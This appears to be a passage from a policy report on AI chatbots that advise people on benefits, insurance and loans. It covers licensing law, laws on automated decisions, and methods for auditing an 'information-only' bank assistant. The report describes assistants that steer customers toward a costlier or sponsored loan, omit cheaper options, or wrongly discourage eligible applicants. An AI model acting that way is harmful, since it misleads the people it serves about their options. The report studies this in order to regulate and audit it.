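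Her case will also be missing from any study of wrongful refusals, because such studies start with refused applications. An agent that discourages eligible people can even make an agency's record look better. Suppose 1,000 eligible people consider applying, and 200 of them have complicated cases like hers. If everyone applies, officials wrongly refuse 50 people, 30 of whom have complicated cases. If an agent discourages all 200 people with complicated cases, officials wrongly refuse only the 20 with simpler cases.

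| | Everyone applies | Agent discourages 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from eligible people | 1,000 | 800 |
| Wrongful refusals | 50 | 20 |
| Wrongful refusals as a share of these applications | 5% | 2.5% |
| Eligible people who go without help | 50 | 220 |

The agency's error rate halves while the number of eligible people without help more than quadruples. The patients in the UnitedHealth case received notices that their coverage was ending, so an investigator could sample the refusals. Here the only record would be a chat log, if the operator kept one, and it would look like an ordinary question and answer.

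New York's auditors and officials disagreed about a similar risk. Of the 140,760 childcare applications submitted through MyCity, 65,369 (46%) were ineligible. The auditors wanted the online form to check the child's age and the household's income and warn people who might not qualify. City officials objected that only the social services agency may determine eligibility, and that the state allows exceptions for special needs, homelessness and other circumstances.

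The auditors replied that the warning could mention the exceptions and need not stop anyone from applying. This would spare some families a pointless form, and the warning could also suggest other services. But it would work only if it explained the exceptions clearly enough for people to tell whether one applied to them. A bare "you may not qualify" would discourage the mother just as the chatbot did.

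### Evidence on how many people give up

A 2004 study of food assistance, cited in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found that about half of eligible people wrongly believed they were ineligible, and would apply if they were sure they qualified. This presumably refers to people who were not receiving the benefit, since recipients would know they qualified. A correct answer about eligibility could help many of these people, but they might readily believe a wrong one that confirms what they already think.

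The SSA's telephone records also show that about 25 million calls in the year to September 2025 ended without service, because the caller hung up or missed a callback, the agency did not call back, or the lines were full. This figure counts calls, not people or claims, and one person may account for several. Many callers will have tried again or used the website.

Neither figure includes people who dropped a valid claim after an automated agent told them they probably did not qualify. Application records alone would not show how many people did this, so an agency would have to contact a random sample of people who got that answer, ask whether they applied, and have a specialist check whether they were eligible.

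### Chatbots that help people claim

The same agents can prevent these losses. The Los Angeles caseworkers answered more questions correctly when they had a chatbot, even a mediocre one, and a claimant without a caseworker could gain more. Propel, a company whose app lets people check their food assistance balance, tested an AI chat for users whose monthly payment had not arrived. Guarino describes the test on the company's behalf in *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits*.

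About 200,000 of Propel's 5 million monthly users have their benefits interrupted, most often because of paperwork. Many could fix the problem by sending in a late form or supplying a missing signature or payslip. If they reapply instead, they start a new 30-day process and may wait up to a month longer than necessary. Propel's chat tried to identify the cause and send each person to the right form, website or phone number for their state. If it could not help, it passed the case to an employee, who contacted the user.

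The chat helped about 1,000 people during one month's payment cycle in spring 2025. In a randomized comparison with a control group, Propel reported "modest but meaningful" improvements in how soon people got their next payment and how many had their benefits restored in the same month. It reported similar improvements in a separate California test that used a fixed series of questions instead of an open chat. Guarino doesn't give the size of either effect, and Propel has an interest in the result. With so few users, employees could handle every difficult case by hand, which a state agency might struggle to do for hundreds of thousands of people.

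Jo and colleagues interviewed ten food assistance applicants, all of whom had been refused at least once, and let them try a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o with a state's policy manual as its main reference. The interviews suggested that a chatbot could make the rules easier to learn and the process less stressful, partly because stigma had made some people reluctant to apply or fully disclose their finances. But the researchers worried about excessive trust. Participants often preferred either a chatbot or a caseworker without clear evidence of which was more reliable, and the researchers recommend that agencies publish performance figures for both.

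The ten interviewees were recruited from an online forum, and most had a university degree and rated their digital skills highly, so they can't represent applicants in general. They had also all applied at least once, so the interviews could not reach people who had given up before applying. Propel had an advantage because its users were already receiving benefits, so its app could detect a missing payment. That method can't detect people who never make a first claim.

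## Insurance and loan recommendations that may need a licence

Unlike a benefits agency describing its own programmes, a business that helps customers choose an insurance policy or a loan often needs a licence, which brings duties towards those customers. General chatbots such as ChatGPT now give this kind of help, and it is unclear whether their operators need a licence. On 21 August 2025 someone put this question to the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), an EU supervisory body.

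The questioner had tried several widely used chatbots and got detailed offers for specific policies from named insurers. Sometimes the chatbot also recommended a level of cover based on the person's details and budget. The question, published as EIOPA's *3407*, is whether such conversations could count as insurance distribution, and what obligations would follow. EIOPA forwarded it to the European Commission, but more than a year later, in September 2026, EIOPA's website still showed no answer.

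### What counts as distributing insurance

*Directive (EU) 2016/97 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the Insurance Distribution Directive, defines distribution broadly. It includes advising on, proposing and concluding insurance contracts, as well as other preparatory work. It also includes ranking policies, or giving information about policies that match a customer's criteria, if the customer can then conclude a contract directly or indirectly through a website or other medium.

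Giving potential customers information about insurance is exempt if the provider takes no "additional steps to assist" in concluding a contract. A similar exemption covers information that someone gives incidentally while doing another job. It also excludes anyone who takes additional steps, even a chatbot company that says insurance is incidental to its business.

The best guide to those steps is EIOPA's *3168*, an answer about comparison websites that William Fry's *EIOPA Clarifies Scope of IDD for Comparison Sites* dates to March 2025. A site that only lists policies and links to insurers' home pages is generally not distributing insurance. The same is generally true of a site that describes a specific policy without recommending it as suitable for a particular customer, and tells anyone interested to contact a distributor of their choice. But a site that asks about things like age, previous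 claims or medical conditions and then suggests specific products is distributing insurance. EIOPA adds that each case depends on its facts.

This answer is hard to apply to chatbots because they have no fixed questionnaire. A user may mention her age and a recent accident in passing, and the chatbot may remember her job from an unrelated conversation. It can then filter policies as closely as a comparison site without asking her anything. The chatbot is probably distributing insurance if the test is whether personal details shaped the suggestions, but it may not be if the test is whether the site required the customer to answer questions. The first reading seems better because EIOPA says the definition generally has to apply broadly.

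### Four replies to one driver

Suppose a 23-year-old in Dublin has bought a used car and asks a general chatbot about insuring it. The conversation goes through four replies.

| The chatbot's reply | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Explains that the excess is the part of a claim she pays herself | Information, not distribution |
| Lists five policies | Information if it is a general list; probably distribution if the chatbot chose them using her details and she can go on to buy one |
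| Names the best policy for her | Looks like advice, which the directive defines as a personal recommendation |
| Starts her application | Distribution |

The legal position first becomes uncertain with the list. When the chatbot names the best policy, its operator can no longer rely on EIOPA's example of a site that recommends nothing to a particular customer. The operator could still argue that the customer cannot buy the policy through the chat, because one of EIOPA's two criteria for comparison sites is the ability to conclude a contract. But in the directive's wording, that condition seems to apply to rankings and information, not to "advising on" contracts. On this reading, a personal recommendation could count as distribution even without a link.

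Once an insurance application begins in a chat, someone is almost certainly distributing insurance, but it may be unclear who. A registered broker might run the application inside the chat while the chatbot company only provides the platform. EIOPA's *2260*, an answer about platforms that sell another company's policies, lists factors that include whose brand the customer sees, who establishes their needs, who collects the premium and whether the platform earns commission.

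Payment also matters because the directive requires a business to register as an intermediary only if it distributes insurance "for remuneration". This includes almost any financial or non-financial benefit that relates to the distribution. A commission on each policy clearly qualifies, but a monthly subscription to a chatbot that also writes emails and plans holidays might not. An insurer's advertisement beside the reply is harder to classify. The same recommendation could therefore require one operator to register but not another, and the driver could not tell from the reply.

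An insurer's own assistant raises fewer doubts, because the directive counts insurers as distributors whether or not they use software. Such assistants may still be fairly limited. Lehtmets (2026) writes in *EIOPA's Third IDD Report*, a summary of EIOPA's latest report on the directive, that insurers use digital tools mostly for internal work, and that the tools customers encounter are mainly for simple products such as motor and travel insurance.

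### What registration would change for the driver

If the chatbot's operator had to register as an intermediary, it would need professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee of more than €1 million per claim. It would also have to act honestly, fairly and professionally in the driver's best interests. It could not accept payments or set sales targets that gave it a reason to recommend one policy when it could offer another that better met her needs.

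Before she bought anything, the operator would have to tell her how it was paid, such as by fee or commission. If she paid a fee directly, it would have to give the amount or the method of calculating it, but the directive has no matching rule for the amount of a commission. The operator would also have to tell her whether its advice rested on a fair and personal analysis, which requires comparing a sufficiently large number of policies on the market. If not, it would have to name the insurers it worked with. That would help with omission, because she would learn, for example, that the chatbot had considered only three insurers.

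The duties are weaker if the operator sells without advising. Any policy it proposes must be consistent with the driver's demands and needs, but only an adviser has to explain why a particular policy would best meet them. An operator that does not advise might propose an adequate policy without mentioning a cheaper one, though this could still breach its duty to act in the driver's best interests.

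The driver could also complain to the authority that supervises the operator and use an independent dispute procedure. Because insurers may use only registered intermediaries, an insurer that paid an unregistered chatbot company to distribute its policies could itself be in breach. National authorities could therefore act against the insurer even if the chatbot company was hard to reach.

### Guidance, targeted support and advice in the UK

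Britain has its own rules, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report to the FCA on AI in consumer finance, describes regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. Guidance gives information or narrows the options without making such a recommendation. Since April 2026, authorised firms have also been able to offer targeted support, a suggestion designed for a group of people with common characteristics.

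A pension provider that explains how contributions work is giving guidance. If it suggests a higher contribution rate to everyone in their forties with small pensions, that could be targeted support. If it studies one customer's income, debts and plans and tells her to contribute 9%, that is advice. Targeted support covers only pensions and investments, so it would not help someone looking for car insurance or a loan.

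In its March 2026 report on the limits of its powers, the FCA said that people who use general-purpose chatbots "aren't receiving regulated advice". They so have no access to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints about financial firms, or to the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays out when a firm fails. But a language model that a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice is likely to fall within the FCA's powers.

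This is hard to reconcile with British law, which generally regulates what a business does, not the technology it uses. A personal recommendation from ChatGPT could read exactly like one from a specialist advice tool. The lawyer Fatchett argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". One possible defence is that the rules apply only to activities carried on "by way of business". A chatbot company is plainly in business, but it could deny that financial advice is part of that business. Mills wants the FCA to examine how this test applies to general tools.

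Mills also sets out five levels of autonomy, from software that a person uses as a tool to an agent that acts while a person monitors it. At the middle level, which he calls "consultant", the AI system recommends and the human decides, much as with the advisory agents in this report. He writes that existing rules work effectively up to this level, but his own table shows that the limits of the FCA's powers are already under pressure there, because personalised recommendations may resemble regulated activity while remaining outside the rules.

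He recommended that the FCA review general chatbots within three to six months of his 6 July report. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to change the law or leave things as they are. *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* (Hughes, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords challenged the FCA in September over whether ChatGPT should come within its remit. The FCA looks unlikely to seek a legal change soon, since its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said in October that it would not advocate one (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026).

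The regulator has been more active with the companies it already supervises. In November it issued a statement on what it expects of firms that use AI agents, including transparent communication with customers (reported in O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*).

### Credit broking inside a chat assistant

In Britain, a business that introduces borrowers to lenders is generally acting as a credit broker and needs FCA authorisation. A chatbot that sends a borrower to a particular lender for a fee could therefore be credit broking even if it never recommends one loan over another.

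One proposed way to handle this is the *Agentic Credit Broking Protocol*, an open standard for loan applications that start inside an AI assistant. ClearScore, a British company that shows people their credit scores and matches them with loans, announced it in April 2026. ClearScore says the assistant currently has to send the user elsewhere for the regulated steps, such as disclosures and consent. Parts of the process also take place in private chats that the broker, the lender and the regulator cannot see.

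ClearScore's *New standard for AI agents to present eligible credit offers* describes a protocol in which the borrower stays in the assistant, which passes her financial information to a broker as structured data. The broker controls the regulated steps and remains legally responsible for them. It also keeps a replayable record, including which assistant was involved, what data the assistant supplied and what the broker did. ClearScore says this lets lenders be sure that their products are sold in a compliant and auditable way.

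The protocol would make it clearer who is responsible, but it may not record how the assistant steers the borrower. Suppose the broker sends back both the 9% loan and the 14% loan for the boiler. The assistant could praise the fixed payments on the more expensive loan and barely describe the cheaper one. The broker's data would show that both loans had been offered. An investigator would also need the text the borrower read to see how the assistant described them, and the broker may not have it. ClearScore describes the information that reaches the broker as structured data, "not free-form text". ClearScore has a commercial interest in a system that keeps brokers involved.

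ClearScore's app for ChatGPT is more limited. The company says it offers guidance, such as steps that could help someone prepare for a future application, without using personal data. This is closer to explaining an insurance excess than to choosing a policy.

### Whether a disclaimer changes the legal result

Suppose the Dublin driver's chatbot adds "This is not insurance advice" below every reply. The disclaimer would probably make little difference under the directive, because distribution includes proposing and ranking policies as well as advising on them. Even if the disclaimer is true, the operator could still be covered. The directive allows for distributors that don't give advice, but it requires them to make this clear to the customer and sets standards for their sales.

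If the chatbot names the best policy for the driver, its reply also contradicts the disclaimer. In its answer on platforms, EIOPA tells national authorities to look at what a business actually does and to consider whether an arrangement is a way around the requirements for intermediaries. It treats the consumer's perspective and the potential for harm as decisive. A prominent notice might affect how the driver understands a general list of policies, but it would be much less convincing beside a personal recommendation. The operator would do better to change the replies, for instance by having the chatbot describe policies without recommending one and tell her to contact a distributor of her choice.

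A disclaimer might matter more in Britain, because the FCA distinguishes between general tools and those deployed specifically for financial advice. A company's description of its product is some evidence of its purpose. But labelling a tool "for information only" would not change its purpose if the firm built it to give mortgage advice.

In October 2026 Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked providers of general chatbots for "clear, proportionate and consistent" disclaimers, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). She set no deadline. In an April survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% correctly answered that there was no formal route for recourse after a general AI tool advised on investment options. A disclaimer could correct this misunderstanding, but it might not change what people buy,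 since disclosing the bank's interest made no measurable difference to investors in the Bayreuth experiment.

### Whether licensing would leave people without help

The main argument against stricter rules is that many people would lose the only help they have. Mills reports that only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, only 30% have life or income protection insurance, and £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. A chatbot company that faced registration, indemnity insurance and liability for every recommendation might instruct its chatbot to refuse financial questions. People who can't afford an adviser would then go back to searching the web.

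Refusing to give advice would do some harm, even if the advice is imperfect. The Los Angeles caseworkers showed that people who know little about a subject can do better with a mediocre chatbot than with none. Mills also found that regulated firms feel unable to give the personalised help that unregulated chatbots already provide, so the current rules may hold back the companies that customers could bring complaints against.

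But licensing does not have to remove the help. Comparison sites that count as distributors still offer free comparisons, and the Dublin driver would probably find one useful. The 9% figure is also a poor guide to her situation, because few people would pay a financial adviser to choose their car insurance. Targeted support shows that regulators can create lighter rules for help that falls short of full advice. Mills suggests waiting until AI is more capable and makes fewer errors before reconsidering whether firms could use it to make such support more individual.

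This reply is less convincing for general chatbots. A comparison site covers a few products and can build its forms around the rules, whereas a user may ask a chatbot about car insurance in the middle of a conversation about a holiday. Requiring a licence for every such answer would be expensive, and the easiest way to comply would be to refuse to answer.

A narrower licensing rule could apply only when the operator earns money from the product or starts the application. It would cover a chatbot that takes commission on a driver's policy, but not one that only explains what an excess is. But an unpaid recommendation can also be wrong. If the chatbot recommended a policy that excluded drivers under 25, a younger driver might discover this only after an accident, with no ombudsman to hear her complaint.

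## Laws that depend on how far an output influences a decision

Licensing rules apply to businesses that help customers choose, while some other laws apply to organisations that use software to make decisions about people. How far these other laws apply depends on how much the software contributes to the decision. Four recent examples are the EU's AI Act, a Colorado law on automated decisions, California's privacy regulations and the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

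Suppose an official at a benefits office uses an AI assistant to handle disability claims. The assistant reads each claimant's file, writes a 250-word summary and suggests an outcome. It suggests refusal in 100 cases. The official spends about a minute on each of these and agrees with the suggestion in 97.

| Law | When it covers a system or decision | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 6 | The system's intended use is on a high-risk list, unless it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions | 2 December 2027 |
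| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | The output is more than a minimal factor in the decision and "affects the outcome" | 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | The technology replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | There is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision | February 2026 |

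### Credit, insurance and benefits in the EU AI Act

The AI Act allows high-risk systems but sets requirements for them, including accuracy and human oversight. An annex lists the uses that count as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the list.

| Area | On the list | Not on the list |
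|---|---|---|
| Credit | Evaluating a person's creditworthiness or producing a credit score | Detecting fraud; helping a customer fill in an application |
| Insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance | Car and home insurance; handling health insurance claims |
| Public benefits | Evaluating eligibility for essential benefits, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them | Choosing which official handles a claim |

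A credit agency's scoring system is on the list even if another company uses the scores to decide, so SCHUFA's argument that it only informs lenders would not help it here. If a private European insurer used a tool like nH Predict to decide when to stop paying for care, the tool would probably fall outside the insurance category, because the draft treats claims handling as separate from assessing risk and setting prices.

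### Tasks that the EU exempts

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. In practice, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, doesn't have to measure influence. It has to show that the system does one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents
- improving finished human work without changing its conclusion
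- comparing completed decisions with earlier ones to find inconsistencies, which a person then reviews
- preparing for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant rules.

Suggesting refusal is none of these. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that analyses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. The disability assistant would therefore be high-risk even if the official read every file carefully. A provider can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by promising human oversight, because oversight is one of those duties.

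If the provider removed the suggestion and kept the summary, the assistant might be exempt. The draft exempts a system that only summarises medical reports, because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word file takes about 20 minutes to read, so in one minute the official can read only the summary. But classification depends on the use the provider intends, so the provider could claim the exemption because it instructs her to read the reports, even if she never does.

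The draft also seems inconsistent about omission. It says a system that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does more than a narrow procedural task. A summary that leaves out a specialist's letter could have a greater effect than such a label, because the official may never learn the letter exists.

Profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from their data, removes the exemption. A summary that gives a claimant's age and the date she stopped working does not necessarily profile her. Adding a prediction that she will probably return to work within six months makes it profiling, even if the summary doesn't suggest an outcome for her claim. Credit scoring almost always involves profiling, so the exemption will rarely help a lender.

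A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting the assistant into one part that summarises and another that recommends. The Commission would assess the parts together if their combined output materially influenced the decision, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption, but they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

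### General assistants and the postponement to 2027

The benefits office might instead buy a general assistant and configure it to read claims and suggest outcomes. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations, so the office would have these as well as its obligations as a user. It is less clear whether an official who pastes a single file into a chatbot has changed its purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

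The company that made the general assistant could also be responsible. According to the European Commission, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's marketing or examples promote them. If its materials present the assistant as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the assistant may count as high-risk.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems in use before the rules start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such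 a change.

The guidelines could also change, and even the final version will not bind the courts. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software company Secure Privacy, says the final version is due by the end of the year.

### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence" in Colorado

Colorado's broad 2024 AI law covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one, meaning roughly that the output assisted the decision and could alter it. The legislature postponed the law in 2025. In April 2026 a large AI developer challenged it in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the challenge, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, and the original law never took effect.

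Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. The law applies to lending, insurance and public benefits, among other areas. It excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. This exclusion would not cover the disability assistant, because it also recommends refusal.

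It is unclear what "affects the outcome" requires. The law names recommending as one way of affecting an outcome, so a recommendation that the official uses might be enough. On a stricter reading, someone would have to show that the recommendation changed the result. Suppose officials who never saw the suggestions would have refused 90 of the same 100 claims. The assistant then produced about 7 extra refusals. The law applies to individual decisions, but an experiment measures influence across a group, so a claimant could not easily tell whether her refusal was one of the extra ones. Colorado's attorney general may issue rules on the meaning of "materially influence", including presumptions and objective indicators, which could settle the question.

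It is also unclear whether the law applies to the benefits office itself. The law covers decisions on eligibility for public benefits, but it places the duties on a "person doing business in Colorado". A private contractor that processes claims would fit this description more easily than a state agency.

If the law applies, the office must tell claimants that it uses the technology. Within 30 days of a refusal, it must explain the decision and the assistant's role in it. The claimant can correct wrong personal data and ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to change the decision, and must consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. A one-minute look at a summary would almost certainly not meet this standard, but the standard applies to the review after a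 refusal, not to the original decision.

The protection is weaker for insurance. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms and consumer data count as complying with the new law in their insurance business. Most of the new law's duties also do not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, which generally include health insurers. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties, and must usually give a business 60 days to fix a correctable violation. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

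### Replacing a decision and influencing one in California

An early draft of the California privacy regulator's rules covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The regulator dropped this provision in 2025. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. An assistant can therefore influence every decision and remain outside the rules if a person is sufficiently involved.

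The regulations count a person as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the decision counts as having no human involvement, even if she signs it.

The regulations would not cover the disability claim, however brief the review, because they apply to businesses, not government agencies, and their list of significant decisions does not include public benefits. The list also omits insurance. It includes lending, but California's privacy act exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law, and that law covers much of what lenders collect from borrowers.

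The test would matter more if a large private landlord used a similar assistant to screen tenants. If an employee followed 97 of 100 suggestions to reject an applicant, the three she overruled would be some evidence that she had the authority to disagree. The one-minute review would be harder to defend, because it would leave her little time to analyse anything besides the output. But the regulations set no minimum review time or override rate.

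A landlord that failed the test would have to tell applicants about the technology before using it and explain on request how the technology reached a result. The landlord would also have to let applicants opt out unless an exception applied, such as when the landlord offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

Britain's test is similar, but it also applies to public authorities. The 2025 Act amended the UK GDPR so that a decision counts as based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling.

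The disability assistant probably profiles claimants, since it evaluates their health or ability to work. Together with the one-minute review, this is a fairly strong argument that the official's involvement is not meaningful. The office could reply that she has the authority to refuse a suggestion and did so three times. It could also argue that some cases are simple enough to decide in a minute, such as when the claimant has not lived in the country long enough to qualify. A one-minute review could therefore be adequate for some claims but not others.

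If her involvement is not meaningful, the claimant has a right to information about the decision and to safeguards like those in Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, such as human intervention. The Act generally allows solely automated decisions with these safeguards, but it keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, including health data. A disability claim usually contains medical evidence, so the office would need the claimant's explicit consent, or a legal basis together with a substantial public interest. If the office has neither, her review, even if it takes only a minute, might determine whether a refusal is lawful.

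### Assistants that only talk to the customer

The borrower with the boiler would get little help from any of these laws. The bank's assistant did not assess whether she could repay a loan, and the Commission's draft excludes customer support and personalised marketing from the credit category. Colorado excludes marketing and "differentiated product recommendations" from its definition of a consequential decision. The California and UK rules, like the SCHUFA test, concern decisions an organisation makes about a person, not her own choice of loan.

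In Colorado, the mother who never applied for childcare support would receive no explanation, because nobody refused her. She might do better under the EU Act. The Commission's draft gives the example of a public health system that invites people to a screening and evaluates whether they are eligible for it. The draft treats this as high-risk even though nobody has applied. A city chatbot that tells a parent she probably doesn't qualify is making a similar evaluation. It could count as high-risk if the city intended it to assess eligibility, but perhaps not if the city presented it as a guide to the rules.

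### Arguments for narrow and broad tests

The main argument for a narrow test is the cost of compliance. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry expected the 2024 law to make companies avoid doing business in the state. The law that replaced it no longer requires impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Broad rules could also discourage useful tools. An organisation might not offer a chatbot like the one that helped the Los Angeles caseworkers if the chatbot had to meet the same requirements as a system that recommends refusing benefits.

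A narrow test can also give offices a reason to review more carefully. If the official read every file for 20 minutes and still agreed with 97 suggestions, her decisions would probably pass the UK test, and the landlord's employee could pass California's in the same way. Under the EU Act, the assistant would be high-risk in either case, so an office that paid for careful review would still have the high-risk duties, though it would find the oversight requirement easier to meet.

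The argument for a broad test is that an office can avoid a narrow one by adding a nominal reviewer, which takes little staff time. If an office receives 10,000 suggestions a year, reviewing each for one minute takes about 170 hours. Reading each file for 20 minutes takes about 3,300 hours, which would require roughly two more full-time officials. An office that expects the one-minute review to satisfy the law has little reason to hire them.

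Regulators may struggle to tell whether an official genuinely reviewed an output. The German and Italian experiment suggests that even an honest official's account of her own review would be weak evidence. Records of which documents she opened, and for how long, would be more useful, but she could have opened them without reading them.

Supporters of narrow tests also make the less convincing argument that these tests are clearer. Before selling a system, a provider can usually check its own description of the system's purpose against the EU list. A California business has to know how its employees review cases in practice, which can change when the office gets busy. The EU's approach is simpler to apply but can miss a summary that steers an official by leaving out information.

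Regulators could make the narrower tests harder to evade by presuming that a review is nominal if the official had too little time to read the evidence. The organisation could still rebut that presumption by showing that a particular case was simple enough to decide in a minute. Colorado's attorney general can adopt presumptions about material influence, and British ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful human involvement.

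## Testing and limiting an information-only agent

An operator can only find out how much its agent influences decisions by testing it. Suppose the bank that lent $6,000 at 14% for the boiler audits its chat assistant, which it describes as information only. The bank offers 12 loans and wants to know whether customers end up with worse ones because of the assistant.

### Writing down the role and labelling conversations

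The auditors start by writing down what the assistant may and may not do. It may explain terms, quote rates and payments, and list every loan a customer qualifies for. It may not recommend a loan, call one the best for the customer or start an application. They need this list because "information only" is too vague to show whether a particular reply broke the rules. The auditors also collect the assistant's instructions, the documents it draws on and the forms it links to, and check that all 12 loans appear in the documents. That check alone would probably have found the missing 9% loan.

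Next they label a sample of past conversations as inform, shape or act, the three levels that Bilal and colleagues used. Those labels describe what the user asked for, so the auditors label the assistant's replies separately. They look for conversations like the boiler exchange, in which a customer asked for a fact and the reply favoured a product. Long chats need dividing by topic before they are labelled. Bilal and colleagues did this for sessions of more than ten user messages, because people often move on to something unrelated without opening a new chat.

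### What an F1 score of 0.71 means

A bank with a million chats a year would need software to label most of them. The classifier that Bilal and colleagues built to identify users' purposes reached an F1 score of about 0.71, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of conversations given a label that deserve it, with recall, the share of conversations deserving the label that receive it:

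F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 conversations belong under "shape". If precision and recall are both 0.71, the classifier gives 300 conversations that label, but 87 of them don't belong there and it misses 87 that do. If precision is 0.95 and recall is 0.57, F1 is still 0.71, but the classifier labels only 180 conversations "shape", so the bank would underestimate their number by 40%.

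The classifier's published score of 0.71 covers 12 detailed purposes, such as comparing products or planning, rather than the three levels. It loses points when it mistakes one kind of "shape" request for another, even though the level is right, so it may do better on the levels than the score suggests. But Bilal and colleagues picked the final version by its score on the same conversations they used to test it, which tends to inflate the result. They also trained it on what users wanted from general chatbots, so the bank would have to train its own classifier to label replies.

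People therefore have to check samples, including conversations the classifier did not flag. In the example with low recall, 129 of the 820 conversations outside the "shape" group belong in it. Staff who read 200 of those 820 at random should find about 31 misclassified conversations, which is enough to reveal the undercount.

Britain's FCA has compared human and automated checks in tests of language models for consumer guidance. In one of two pilots described in *Money talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote simple definitions of 241 financial terms. FCA staff scored each definition, while software measured how readable it was and how closely its meaning matched a reference definition. The staff rated between 82% and 96% of definitions as accurate, depending on the model and the prompt. Their overall scores had almost no relation to the automated ones. Some text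 was easy to read but misleading, such as an example implying that money from a debit card is "magic". Several staff also found it hard to score consistently, so the bank should have two people label each sampled conversation.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that expert and automated checks complement each other. They suggest testing a second language model as a judge, but doubt that it could replace manual review altogether.

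### Paired conversations

To find out what changes the assistant's replies, the auditors run pairs of test conversations that differ in one feature. In each conversation, an invented customer asks about borrowing $6,000 for a boiler. The auditors vary which loan the bank promotes, the order of the loans in the assistant's documents, or the customer's apparent background. They keep her income and credit history the same, because those could justify a different answer.

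Suppose they run 200 pairs in which the bank promotes the 14% loan in one conversation but not in the other. In 150 pairs, the assistant favours the same loan both times. In 40, it favours the 14% loan only when the bank promotes that loan, and in 10 only when the bank does not. The net shift towards the 14% loan is 30 of 200 pairs, or 15 percentage points. If promotion had no effect, the 50 pairs that differ should split roughly evenly, and a split of 40 to 10 would be very rare.

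The 10 changes in the opposite direction may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), a study of which brands chatbots name, treats a single answer as one random draw and recommends repeating questions and reporting a margin of error. The bank should also run some pairs of identical questions to see how much the replies vary by chance.

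Testers should also promote each loan in turn. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsored airlines at random in every trial, so that a model's tendency to recommend a well-known airline would not be mistaken for favouritism towards sponsors. They also tried two rewordings of the sponsorship instruction and found no significant difference in how often models recommended the sponsored flight.

The evidence is mixed on whether customers' backgrounds change the advice they get. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) varied only cues such as gender, caste and education in requests for financial advice, and found substantial changes in the projected sums and the framing. Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, found almost no such effect when three models recommended New York flats to 150 invented renters. Lo varied the renter's name and whether the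 renter had a housing voucher, and 47 of 48 comparisons showed no significant difference. The exception favoured voucher holders, whose recommended flats were about $28 a month closer in rent to the cheapest suitable ones. Asking the same question twice changed the results more than changing the renter's identity did.

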